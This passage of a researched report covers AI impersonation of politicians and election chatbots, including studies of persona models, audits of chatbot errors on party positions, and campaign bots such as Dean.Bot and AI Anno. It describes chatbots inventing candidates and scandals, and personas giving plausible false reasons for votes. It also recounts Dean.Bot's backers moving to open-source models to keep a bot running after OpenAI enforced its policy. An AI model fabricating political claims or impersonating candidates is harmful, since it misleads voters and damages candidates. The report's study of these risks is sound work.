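The comparison favored GPT-4 Turbo, which produced tidy prose each time. Panellists speak off the cuff, and speech that sounds fine on television can look clumsy in a transcript. Steffen Herbold, who led the study, conceded in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that "the setting was a bit unfair", and said that the team had expected the model to do better on coherence. The researchers ruled out answer length and spelling errors as explanations, but other features also make transcribed speech look odd.

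Much of the imitations' advantage might have disappeared if the panellists had written their answers instead of speaking them. This is a serious problem for the claim in the study's title that the imitations are more authentic, relevant and coherent than the originals. It matters less for the risk to voters, because readers can accept an invented statement as a politician's even if it sounds no better than the politician.

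Participants also had no warning that some of the answers might be fake. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested people who had been warned. They told 501 participants that half of the short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump they would see were fabricated, and gave them the correct answer after each guess. Accuracy was about 85 percent for video with sound and 57 percent for transcripts alone, where guessing would have given 50 percent. In another experiment, the researchers didn't mention fakes and asked 200 people what came to mind. People expressed suspicion in only 7.3 percent of their responses to fabricated transcripts, compared with 4.8 percent of their responses to real ones.

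A warning might therefore have changed the *Question Time* results less than one would hope. The evidence is indirect, because nothing in Groh and colleagues' study suggests that a language model wrote the fabricated speeches. They also chose both real and fabricated speeches so that half of them clashed with the president's known views, which meant that participants couldn't use a politician's positions to spot the fakes, as a well-informed voter often could.

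The *Question Time* raters agreed only modestly. Two people judged each item, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent such ratings are, reached 0.55 at most, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.38 between the two raters. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. Random disagreement tends to obscure real differences, so it is unlikely to have created the model's lead, and averaging over 520 answers removes most of this noise. But the rating of any single answer is unreliable, so the data are a poor guide to which politicians are easiest to imitate.

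The hardest objection to settle is that people who know the speaker well may be harder to fool. Among participants who said they were at least somewhat familiar with the speaker, the differences in ratings were no longer statistically significant. The researchers argue that this group was too small and that its ratings were distributed almost exactly as in the full sample. That is plausible, but the result does not rule out the objection. Even the difference between right and wrong speakers was no longer significant in this group, which suggests that the test could not have detected much.

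*Who are you?* (2026) tested whether people could tell someone they knew well from an AI imitation. The paper's lead author built the imitation from ten years of their own personal messages, using prompts without fine-tuning. People who had known the author for between 2 and 13 years then tried to pick out the real person. They chose the program more often than they chose humans pretending to be the author, but less often than they chose the author. Because the study had one target and at most 20 rounds, the researchers offer this ordering only as a hypothesis. If it holds, knowing someone well helps people detect an imitation but doesn't fully protect them, and very few voters know a candidate that well.

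### Detection software and the demand for disclosure

If a social network used the detection program, most of the statements it flagged would probably be real. The program was 89 percent accurate on the *Question Time* answers, but half of those were fake, whereas most political statements online are presumably real. If 100 of 10,000 statements were AI-generated and the program was right 89 percent of the time for both kinds, it would catch 89 fakes and wrongly flag 1,089 real statements, so only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. Herbold and colleagues add that more sophisticated generation methods may fool such detectors.

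The other remedy is disclosure. More than 85 percent of participants agreed that any use of AI in public debates has to be made explicit, and that people need to know what data the system was built on. They were split on whether to restrict AI to specific circumstances. Most doubted that it could contribute anything valuable to debates, but many supported its use as long as it was done openly.

The researchers then revealed which answers GPT-4 Turbo had written and asked the same questions again. More than 90 percent of participants did not change their opinions. Those who did tended to say they knew less about AI than they had thought. They also became more favorable to AI in debates and more convinced that it needs regulation. Of the 248 people who left a comment, 26 said they couldn't tell humans and AI apart, while seven said the polish of some answers had made them suspicious.

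These figures measure what people want, not what a label would do. No participant rated an answer labelled "AI-generated", so the study did not test whether a label would make readers less likely to believe the speaker said it, or whether they would remember the position and forget the label.

### Posts in the name of members of Congress

Helm and colleagues call their imitations of members of Congress "digital twins" and describe the generated posts as largely indistinguishable from real ones. No people judged the posts, and the classifier's results are weaker than that description suggests.

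The researchers sampled 100 members, divided each member's posts at January 1, 2023, and used the older ones for retrieval. From the newer ones they drew 200 at random. They kept 100 as examples of real writing and gave Llama 3 8B the first 20 characters of each of the other 100 to complete. They compressed the embeddings of all the real and generated posts to a few dimensions and used the classifier to find the straight boundary that best separated the two groups. The resulting score, τ (tau), is zero when the groups are indistinguishable and rises as they become easier to separate.

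Two batches of real posts from the same member will differ a little by chance. The researchers call the score for separating two such batches the member's practical lower bound. An imitation passed for real posts in this test if it scored at or below the lower bound of the member it imitated, and 16 did.

The study also reports that 63 of the imitations scored below the highest lower bound found for any member, which is a much easier standard to meet. Suppose a member's own lower bound is 0.05, the imitation scores 0.12, and the highest lower bound among all 100 members is 0.15. The imitation would count among the 63, even though the classifier separated it much more easily than the member's real posts. The highest of 100 noisy scores is bound to be unusual, so the figure of 63 is only weak evidence for the study's conclusion about "the majority of congresspersons".

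The set-up helped the model in several ways. Twenty characters are enough for "I voted against the", which already reveals the position. The same embedding model chose the old post for retrieval and produced the numbers the classifier used, so retrieval made the imitation more similar to the real post on the measure that decided the result. The researchers also removed every refusal, such as a statement that the model could not create content that defames or harasses others, along with an equal number of real posts. The model rarely or never refused for most members, but for one it refused 95 times out of 100, which left the classifier only five imitations.

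A stronger classifier and a harder writing task gave nearly the opposite result. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, given only the name and a policy topic. A classifier trained on thousands of examples distinguished real tweets from imitations with 95 to 97 percent accuracy. Another, which used only eight measurements such as reading difficulty and emotional tone, was 84 to 96 percent accurate. The most useful measurement was perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The imitations were more predictable than the real tweets.

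The imitations also got the mood wrong. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), Obama's and Trump's real tweets each had a median of about 20. GPT-4o's imitations had a median of 97 for Obama and 76 for Trump, while Gemini's imitations of Trump scored 3, much more negative than his real tweets.

This test probably made detection too easy. The models wrote thousands of tweets per politician on just economics and healthcare, so the tweets were repetitive. Based on the paper's figures, Trump's 3,000 real tweets contain roughly 5,000 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations contain only about 600. A campaign or an impersonator would choose a handful of the best posts, perhaps edit them, and publish only those. Together, the two studies suggest that software can often catch imitations in bulk if it has plenty of the person's writing to compare them with, but a voter usually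 sees one message and has nothing to compare it with.

The congressional posts did contain some information about how members vote. For 13 bills, Helm and colleagues had each imitation write posts about 20 questions on the bill, then predicted a member's vote from the known votes of members whose imitations responded most similarly. The median accuracy was 87 percent, compared with 62 percent when they used the retrieved old posts alone. For some bills, though, assuming that everyone votes with their party worked better. The method also requires knowing how other members voted, so it doesn't show that a reader could learn a member's position from the imitation's posts.

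### Plausible reasons for votes nobody cast

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* compares imitations of politicians with their recorded votes. The researchers prompted models to vote as 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024, on which the members had cast 27,770 real votes. Each prompt described the member and included speeches about the proposal from the parliament's political groups, without the speakers' names or affiliations. In the version that worked best, Llama 3.1 70B first wrote out the member's reasons and then voted for or against the proposal or abstained.

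This version reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 combines two things: how often a predicted vote was right, and how many of the real votes of that kind the model found. A perfect score is 1. About 77 percent of the real votes were in favor, so a program that always predicts "for" would already score 0.666. Broken down by group, the results look quite different from the overall figure:

| Political group | Always predicting "for" | Persona of each member |
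|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Greens | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The personas of liberals and social democrats look the most accurate, but they predict votes barely better than assuming that these members vote for everything. Even without a persona, the same model supported 43 of the 47 proposals, so its votes had to change little to match theirs. The personas are much more informative about the right-wing groups, but they also misrepresent those groups most often. The model almost never predicted an abstention, although abstaining is sometimes the most deliberate choice a politician can make.

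Much of the information came from the party label. In a test with a smaller Llama model, the member's name alone scored 0.681, barely above always predicting "for". Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding age, birthplace, country and other details raised it only to 0.728. Such a persona is close to a model of the party with a politician's name attached. It will tend to miss the occasions when the politician breaks with the party, which may be what a voter wants to know about.

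The written reasons make the errors more convincing. Speaking as a member for the Irish party Sinn Féin, Llama defended a law on restoring nature, rejected the idea that it would harm farmers, and cited "a duty to act in the best interests of our planet". The real member voted against the law. The researchers warn that such reasons can include facts from a politician's life and sound plausible while defending a position the politician did not take, and that someone could use them to spread false information about why a politician voted a certain way. They don't count how often this happened, so the example shows only that it can. A false motive is much harder to disprove than a wrong vote, which is easy to check, because the parliament's records contain votes but not motives.

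The personas' positions also depended on the arguments in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, personas from the far left and far right changed their votes far more often than centrist ones. In a chatbot, the voter would supply the arguments. A voter who argues with a far-right candidate's persona might therefore get it to abandon the candidate's position, and then believe that the candidate had conceded the point.

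### Newer models and real campaigns

Only the *Question Time* experiment measured belief in imitations of many named people, and its finding is fairly narrow. Readers who had no reason for suspicion accepted a single written answer from GPT-4 Turbo at least as readily as a transcript of the real person. The Congress study found that a small, free model can sometimes imitate a politician's posts closely, at least as measured by a simple classifier. The European study showed that a persona can argue well for something the politician opposed, but nobody has tested how many people would believe those arguments.

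All of these models are old. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and the Llama models date from 2024. Current models write better and can take in far more of a politician's past statements at once, so their imitations are probably harder to spot. They might also state the politician's positions correctly more often. It is hard to say which improvement is larger, but a persona that sounds more like the candidate without becoming more accurate would do more harm than GPT-4 Turbo did. Newer models may also refuse requests that GPT-4 Turbo accepted every time.

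GPT-4 Turbo had another advantage over a campaign chatbot. It came out two years after the last of the broadcasts, so its training data probably included a good deal about how the arguments of 2020 and 2021 turned out. A chatbot in the last week of a campaign has to answer questions about that morning's events, on which the candidate may not yet have spoken.

The researchers also let the model choose its own position. Someone running a disinformation campaign would dictate one, such as a promise to cut pensions, and Herbold and colleagues say that future work needs to study whether people would still find the answers authentic. The further the invented position is from what voters expect, the more likely they are to doubt it. But a false statement needs to differ only slightly from a candidate's real position to lose the candidate votes, and the swapped-name results, which suggest that readers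 notice large mismatches, are little evidence that they would notice small ones.

Campaigns also differ from a survey in ways that could make voters either more or less likely to believe a chatbot. Voters exchange several messages with it, which gives it more chances to make mistakes and more time to win their trust. Persuasion experiments address the separate question of whether the messages change anyone's vote. A more useful test of belief would have a consenting candidate send voters both real and generated messages, label some of the generated ones, and ask voters a week later what the candidate's position is and who wrote the message.

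## Chatbots that misstate party positions

Chatbots that aren't imitating anyone can also give voters the wrong idea of a party. If someone asks ChatGPT or Gemini what a party would do about rents, the chatbot may describe a policy the party doesn't hold, in the same assured tone it uses for correct answers. The chatbot's maker has nothing to gain from the mistake, and hardly any reader would take the reply for an official statement, but it still misstates the party's position. General chatbots also probably reach far more voters than campaign bots do.

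Estimates of how many voters use chatbots this way depend heavily on the question asked. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* describes a survey of 2,005 British adults just before the local and devolved elections of May 2026. One in five had used an AI service to find out about those elections, according to Lepper (2026), and almost half worried that chatbots were giving inaccurate information. The services in the poll included Google's AI Overviews, which appear above search results without the user requesting them, so some of that fifth may never have opened a chatbot.

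Fewer people ask a chatbot how to vote. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, cites figures showing that nearly 5 percent did so before the same British elections and that one voter in seven was open to it. In the Netherlands, a University of Amsterdam survey (2025) found that 17 percent of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 6 percent of those 55 and over. In the United States, caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

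### Errors about candidates and polling day

For *Electoral Hallucinations*, the British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the Scottish election of May 2026. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* reports that the researchers asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies. About 56 percent of the answers were entirely accurate and 34 percent contained errors. The remaining tenth were presumably refusals or answers that didn't address the question. The blog post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* puts the share of wrong answers at 44.4 percent, apparently by counting that tenth as wrong too.

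Replika did worst, with errors in 56 percent of its answers, but it is a companion chatbot that few people would consult about an election. Without it, the average error rate would be about 28.5 percent, assuming each service gave the same number of answers. The other four ranged from 9 percent for Grok to 46 percent for ChatGPT.

Some of the mistakes were about procedure, such as the election date or whether voters needed to bring identification. Others were about people, and Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services* reports that the services invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal. An invented scandal could make a real candidate lose votes, and the candidate might never learn that a chatbot had mentioned it.

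One day and three constituencies are too small a sample to rank the services. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes McQue's reporting, describes an American study of seven chatbots in October 2026 that had different results. In that study, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. ChatGPT was wrong roughly one time in ten, and Claude one time in three. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

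### The Wahl-O-Mat as an answer key

To check a chatbot's account of a party's policy, a researcher first has to establish what the policy is. In Germany, researchers can use the parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, the Federal Agency for Civic Education's voting advice application. Before each major election, the agency sends the parties 38 statements, and each party officially answers "Agree", "Disagree" or "Neutral".

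*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) collects 418 statements from eleven elections between 2021 and 2023, and 67 parties' answers to them. The study tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere on each statement ten times, and scored their replies the way the Wahl-O-Mat scores a voter's. A reply earns 1 point if it matches the party's answer, half a point if it is one step away, and 0 if it is the opposite. If a party agrees with four statements and the model answers "Agree", "Neutral", "Disagree" and "Neutral", the score is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent.

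All six models leaned towards the left and the Greens. GPT-4o matched the Greens 74 percent of the time, the centre-right CDU/CSU 50 percent and the far-right AfD 37 percent. These figures measure the answers a model gives when nobody has asked it to speak for a party, so a model could score 37 percent for the AfD and still describe AfD policy accurately.

A second experiment came closer to testing that knowledge. Batzner and colleagues told ChatGPT 3.5 that it was a particular parliamentary leader, gave the leader's name, party, gender, birth year and education, and repeated the questionnaire.

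| Leader in the prompt | Match with own party, no persona | Match with own party, as the leader | Best-matching party, as the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolf Mützenich (SPD) | 61.6% | 66.7% | Greens, 68.2% |
| Friedrich Merz (CDU/CSU) | 54.7% | 67.8% | CDU/CSU, 67.8% |
| Katharina Dröge (Greens) | 63.5% | 70.0% | Greens, 70.0% |
| Christian Dürr (FDP) | 53.3% | 61.0% | FDP, 61.0% |
| Alice Weidel (AfD) | 43.3% | 55.9% | CDU/CSU, 63.8% |
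| Dietmar Bartsch (Left) | 58.8% | 65.4% | Greens, 67.1% |

Every persona moved towards its own party, but only three of the six ended up closest to it. The Weidel persona matched the CDU/CSU better than the AfD, the party she leads. Its 56 percent match with the AfD is weak, because a program that answered "Neutral" to every statement would get at least half a point for each and so score at least 50 percent. Newer models probably do better, but the same baseline applies to any model scored this way.

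The researchers also tried prompts that began "I am", which presented the user as the politician. They expected a weaker effect because the model wasn't told to play anyone, but the answers shifted about as much. When the user claimed to be Merz, the match with the CDU/CSU rose by 8.7 points. Voters who mention which party they support might therefore get different answers from the same chatbot, although the experiment used only the names of well-known politicians.

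### Where a paraphrase changes the policy

A chatbot can also change the meaning of a party's official answer when paraphrasing it. *GermanPartiesQA* includes the Wahl-O-Mat statement "The right of recognized refugees to family reunification is to be abolished." If a party answers "Disagree" and a voter asks a chatbot where the party stands, the chatbot might reply, "The party supports family reunification for refugees."

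The reply resembles the party's position but differs from it in two ways. First, it leaves out "recognized". German law distinguishes recognized refugees from people with subsidiary protection, a weaker status. In 2025, Germany suspended family reunification for most people with subsidiary protection but not for recognized refugees. A party that favored the suspension could still have answered "Disagree". Second, the reply turns opposition to abolishing a right into support for it, though the party might want to keep the right with much stricter conditions.

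A voter who wants tighter rules could rule out this party because of a policy it never adopted. A benchmark would still award the full point, because the chatbot's sentence converts back into "Disagree". The official answer is also only one word, which can't express the conditions a party would attach. The chatbot has to supply the missing detail, and may take it from old news coverage or the views of similar parties.

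### Comparing parties is easier than describing one

Language models seem to have particular difficulty getting the strength of a commitment right. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on four parties from Japan and four from South Korea. They used the Manifesto Project, in which trained coders assign each segment of a manifesto to a policy category. The share of segments in a category measures how much a party wrote about an issue, not which side it took.

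The researchers sorted these shares into four levels, from "not a stated priority" (under 1 percent) to "core priority" (10 percent or more). They then used two prompts to ask about the same facts. In one, the model had to place a single party on the four levels. In the other, it had to name which of a country's four parties emphasized the issue most and which least. They ran each prompt in a separate conversation without retrieval, so a model couldn't consult its other answers.

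The models correctly named the party with the most emphasis 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for always giving the best fixed answer. When they had to place a single party, they were right 22 percent of the time, while always choosing "not a stated priority" would have scored 38 percent. Even with near misses counted as correct, they scored 59 percent, below the 81 percent for the best fixed answer.

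The models mostly erred by overstating how much a party prioritized an issue. They rated an issue as a moderate or core priority in 72 percent of cases, when this was true of 34 percent. Attia and Chudziak suggest that ordinary text contains many claims that one party cares more about welfare than another, but few about how much. This would explain why ranking the parties by a model's inflated ratings identified the right party about as often as asking the model to compare them directly.

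The test is harsh. A party that devotes 4 percent of its manifesto to the environment counts as giving it minor emphasis, though many people would call that moderate. Attia and Chudziak acknowledge that the four levels may have been too coarse to capture everything the models could distinguish. Still, a voter who asks a chatbot whether a party cares about an issue will probably be told that it does, and would learn more by asking which party cares most.

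The system prompt had also told the models to say when they weren't confident rather than guess. Claude Sonnet declined to place the party more than half the time. The other six each declined at most about 15 percent of the time. They were hardly more accurate when they guessed, so a confident tone did not indicate that an answer was correct.

### How a wrong position becomes a wrong recommendation

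A chatbot that recommends a party relies on assumptions about where all the parties stand, which the voter doesn't see. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) examined such recommendations using data from 6,022 Germans who had reported their vote in a survey after the 2025 election. Respondents had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy versus growth, and had rated each issue's importance to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these numbers in files of 20 respondents, without their age, education or class, and asked which party each respondent should support.

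For comparison, they built a simple model of a voting advice application, with party positions from a survey of country experts. It measures how well a voter and a party match, which political scientists call congruence:

congruence = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A perfect match scores zero. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration (importance 5), 4 on taxes (importance 2) and 6 on climate (importance 3). A conservative party at 8, 7 and 7 is 1, 3 and 1 points away. Multiplying each distance by the issue's importance gives it a score of −(5 + 6 + 3), or −14. A party further to the right, at 11, 5 and 10, scores −(10 + 2 + 12), or −24, so the conservatives are the better match. But if a chatbot wrongly puts the conservatives at 5 on immigration, their score drops to −29 and the chatbot recommends the other party, and the voter sees only the recommendation,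 not the error behind it.

Something like this may have happened with the AfD. Gemini recommended it to 29 percent of respondents, about 1.5 times as often as the expert model did, though only 15 percent had voted for it. The extra recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, or that the AfD appears more often in its training data. Gemini recommended Die Linke, the left-wing party, to under 2 percent of respondents, compared with 5 percent for the expert model, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a party that split from Die Linke.

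For most respondents, though, Gemini recommended a party that fitted their stated views at least as well as the one they had chosen themselves. It recommended a better match to just over half, the same party to just over a third, and a worse match to about 12 percent. Its recommendation was the same as the expert model's for nearly 70 percent of respondents.

Switching to Gemini's choice was almost guaranteed to improve voters' scores somewhat, because Gemini was given only the three issues that the score counts, while the voters had also weighed other policies, the candidates and the parties' records in government. People who had voted for the BSW or Die Linke gained the most by this measure, probably more because of the missing issues than because they had chosen badly. The comparison with the expert model is fairer, because both models used the same three answers. In that comparison, Gemini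 chose a worse match for 32 percent of voters, usually a party from the same side of politics.

Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority found a stronger tendency for chatbots to favour a few parties. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) describes a comparison of four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established Dutch voting aids. In over 56 percent of cases, the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80 percent. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV came first in 30 percent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 percent.

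The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democrats and several smaller parties, even when the user's views exactly matched one of them. That is much harder to defend than often recommending the same two parties, which could be correct if many voters are closest to them. The chatbots favored parties at both ends of the political spectrum, so a fixed left-wing bias doesn't explain the pattern. Prominence fits better, because the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won the most seats at the previous election and the AfD gets a great deal of coverage. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots favor certain parties in Denmark too.

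### Services that answer from manifestos

Some services try to solve the problem with retrieval, which gives the model the parties' own texts. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes two German services. WAHLWEISE appeared in 2024, before elections in three eastern states, and Wahl.Chat appeared a few weeks before the 2025 federal election. Users can ask what a party plans and get an answer in ordinary language without reading the manifesto.

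Attia and Chudziak's study gives some reason to expect this to work, since the share of correct placements rose from 22 to 96 percent when the prompt included the correct levels for all four parties. But that prompt already contained the answers. A manifesto service has to find the right passage, and the model then has to paraphrase it without the kind of error described above. If the manifesto doesn't address the question, the only correct answer is that the party has published no position, and models often fail to give it. Wahl.Chat also uses Perplexity, an AI search service, to add current information from the web, so users have to notice which statements come from the party and which from elsewhere. Finding the right passages doesn't guarantee an accurate answer either. The Flemish coalition personas had the relevant manifesto passages and still produced provisions that no manifesto contained.

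Less careful services have already failed in public. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local parties complained about AI-built voting aids, one of which reportedly recommended parties that weren't standing. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026), the interior minister, Heerma, named keus.nl, which ran on Claude and which its creator had by then taken offline. Heerma said that even very strict instructions didn't make such tools reliable, and that no Dutch authority had the power to act against them. He advised parties that found errors to contact the provider themselves. To do that, a small local party would first have to learn that the tool existed, and then ask it enough questions to find the mistakes.

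### Voters with little interest in politics

The people who use voting advice applications are mostly young, educated and already interested in politics, so the tools mainly reach those who need them least. Chatbots are in apps that people already use, and they can explain an unfamiliar term or answer a follow-up question. Atkinson and Saproza found that following Gemini's advice would have improved the match 43 percent more for the least politically interested respondents than for the most interested, and 32 percent more for the least educated than for the most educated. The three-issue measure may exaggerate these benefits, but people who know little about the parties would plausibly gain most from information that is easy to get.

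*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, summarizes an experiment in which people who used a chatbot to research political issues learned as much as those who used a search engine. This is compatible with Demos's high error rate, because the participants looked up widely discussed national issues, while Demos asked about individual constituencies. The result is reassuring about general political knowledge, but it doesn't establish that chatbots describe each party's position correctly.

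The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, and Brazil banned such advice in March 2026. Erikson objects that a ban would take an accessible source of information away from voters who are unlikely to read a manifesto, and proposes independent audits of chatbots' accuracy. In Germany, an auditor could start with the parties' official Wahl-O-Mat answers. Auditing is much harder in local elections, where parties often publish little and there may be no comparable record. Chatbots also have less information about these parties. In a follow-up study that Erikson cites, the Dutch authority found that chatbots recommended local parties far less often than national ones, even though the elections were for municipal councils.

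## Campaign chatbots built by candidates and their supporters

A candidate who dislikes how ChatGPT describes their policies can offer voters a different chatbot. The candidate or a friendly group chooses the documents the chatbot draws on and decides whether it speaks as the candidate or only about them. Politicians and their supporters in the United States, Japan and Britain have tried this since late 2023. Some found it surprisingly hard to limit a chatbot's answers to what the politician had decided.

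### Dean.Bot

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, anyone could visit Dean.Bot and talk aloud with an imitation of Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that the start-up Delphi built the bot for We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Phillips. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it acts independently of the candidate. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers started We Deserve Better, and the investor Bill Ackman gave it $1 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024).

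A message on the site told visitors that the Phillips chatbot was an AI voice bot that "sounds like him and is programmed to draw on his ideas". It also warned that the bot might say things that were wrong or "shouldn't be said". Anyone who read the message knew that a machine was speaking, but the warning applied to every answer, so it didn't help visitors tell which ones Phillips agreed with.

It is unclear whether Phillips had any say in the bot, and his campaign did not respond to Spectrum News's request for comment. OpenAI, whose model powered the bot, said it had removed a developer's account for "knowingly violating" its policies, which banned both political campaigning and impersonating someone without consent. OpenAI did not specify which of these Dean.Bot had done. Since the bot was plainly campaigning, OpenAI did not need to find out whether Phillips had agreed to it. Delphi replied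 that it had mistakenly believed OpenAI's terms allowed a supportive committee to "create a clone of him", and apologized to OpenAI and We Deserve Better. The super PAC also had a reason not to involve Phillips closely, since reviewing the bot's answers with him could have cast doubt on its independence.

The PAC tried to keep the bot running. Krisiloff, a former chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The Washington Post that after the newspaper raised OpenAI's rules with him, he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The new version stayed up until late on Friday, January 19, when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi switched the bot off. The following Monday, a day before the primary, the site displayed a message that DeanBot was "away campaigning right now". Delphi banned political organizations from its platform. We Deserve Better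 would not comment further.

This was the first known case of OpenAI restricting the use of its models in a political campaign. The restriction worked only because Delphi gave in, since the bot no longer needed OpenAI's model by then. A PAC with its own programmer could have kept an open-weight version online through election day.

### Ashley, a caller with its own name

A month earlier, a campaign in Pennsylvania had avoided some of these problems by not imitating its candidate. Shamaine Daniels, a Harrisburg city council member, was seeking the Democratic nomination to run against the Republican congressman Scott Perry. Over a weekend in December 2023, an AI caller named Ashley phoned thousands of likely primary voters for her. *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller* (2023) reports that Civox, the company behind Ashley, chose a robotic voice and had it disclose that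 it was an AI, though no law required this.

Ashley spoke about Daniels and never as her, so it was not a persona model. Voters could treat a wrong answer as they would a mistake by a badly briefed volunteer. The campaign also had several ways of dealing with mistakes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023). When Ashley had no answer, it offered to have a person get in touch. Staff could read the transcripts and contact the voter afterwards, and the system recorded the reason for each decision. Outsiders had much less information, because Civox disclosed only that it used more than 20 models, some of them open-source, and would not name them.

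Voters' reactions varied. David Fish, 63, could tell at once that the caller wasn't human and liked that it "didn't try to fool me". A spokesman for Daniels told iNFOnews that many others gave one-word answers, as people do with a bank's phone menu. Nobody ran the same calls without the disclosure, so it is hard to tell whether it put them off. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of the texting company Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some people write more when they know they are texting an AI. That is an anecdote from someone selling the product, but it suggests that disclosure doesn't necessarily make people less willing to talk.

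Daniels's main argument for Ashley was its low cost. She had no large donors, and the caller let her reach voters early, in more than 20 languages, while she was still working out her policies. Neither she nor Civox would disclose the price, though Civox said it was well below that of paid human callers and above that of ordinary robocalls. Cheap calls would help a poorly funded candidate most if rivals did not buy them too, but Civox already had more demand than it could meet, so any advantage was unlikely to last.

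### Takahiro Anno's avatar

Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer, gave a bot his own identity when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without an established party's backing. His avatar, "AI Anno", answered 8,600 questions during a continuous 17-day livestream, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. blu3mo's *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, a summary of a talk by three of the avatar's developers, gives about 7,400 questions in 16 days. The two counts may come from different dates.

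The system searched Anno's policy material, filtered the results, had GPT-4 write an answer, and then checked that answer for invented content. Most of the answers came from a 93-page policy document. *GPT-4o + LangChain によるカテゴリ生成とカテゴリ分類* ("Generating and assigning categories with GPT-4o and LangChain"), a blog post by one of the campaign's engineers (Shimizu 志水, 2024), reports that the avatar gave a fixed reply when the document had too little information. The reply apologized that the avatar was still learning and could not answer, and the campaign saved the question.

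Nobody could predict what voters would ask, so the engineers had GPT-4o sort the unanswered questions by subject. It worked in batches of 15 and proposed categories for each batch. Because it never saw all the questions together, it came up with about 200 main categories. The engineers then had it merge these into seven, with three subcategories each. They corrected a few overlaps by hand and had it sort the questions again. Experts in each field wrote new answers to the sorted questions for the avatar to use.

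A voter who asked about something missing from the platform therefore got an apology instead of a guess, and a person decided what the avatar would tell the next voter. This is slower than letting GPT-4 make up an answer, but it avoids committing the candidate to a policy he has never considered. Journalists and rivals could also check the avatar's answers on the public livestream. There is less evidence about accuracy. The developers describe the check for invented content but give no error rate, and the public could not hear the phone calls the avatar took.

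Anno finished fifth of 56 candidates with more than 150,000 votes, and in July 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament. His new party, Team Mirai, kept using the avatar. In an election notice published by Mie Prefecture, the party told voters that AI Anno was taking questions by phone. The avatar's effect on his vote can't be separated from that of the rest of his campaign, which also invited the public to propose changes to his manifesto. One user suggested public funding for a vaccine for pregnant women, and the campaign added it to the platform within a day. For a later manifesto, Team Mirai received about 9,700 suggestions, nearly all through a chatbot, and accepted 348. Schneier and Sanders stress that Anno decides which suggestions to accept, so the software can only pass policy ideas on.

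### "AI Mark" in Leeds

Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, launched a bot in August 2025 that was tied much less closely to written policy. West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself* reports that a local company, Neural Voice, built it for free from his contributions in Parliament, his social media profiles and his correspondence with constituents. Sewards recalls in *What 'AI Mark' taught me about the realities of the new technology* that the bot was based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and that he recorded about two hours of speech so it could copy his voice. He wanted something like a clever voicemail for when his office was closed.

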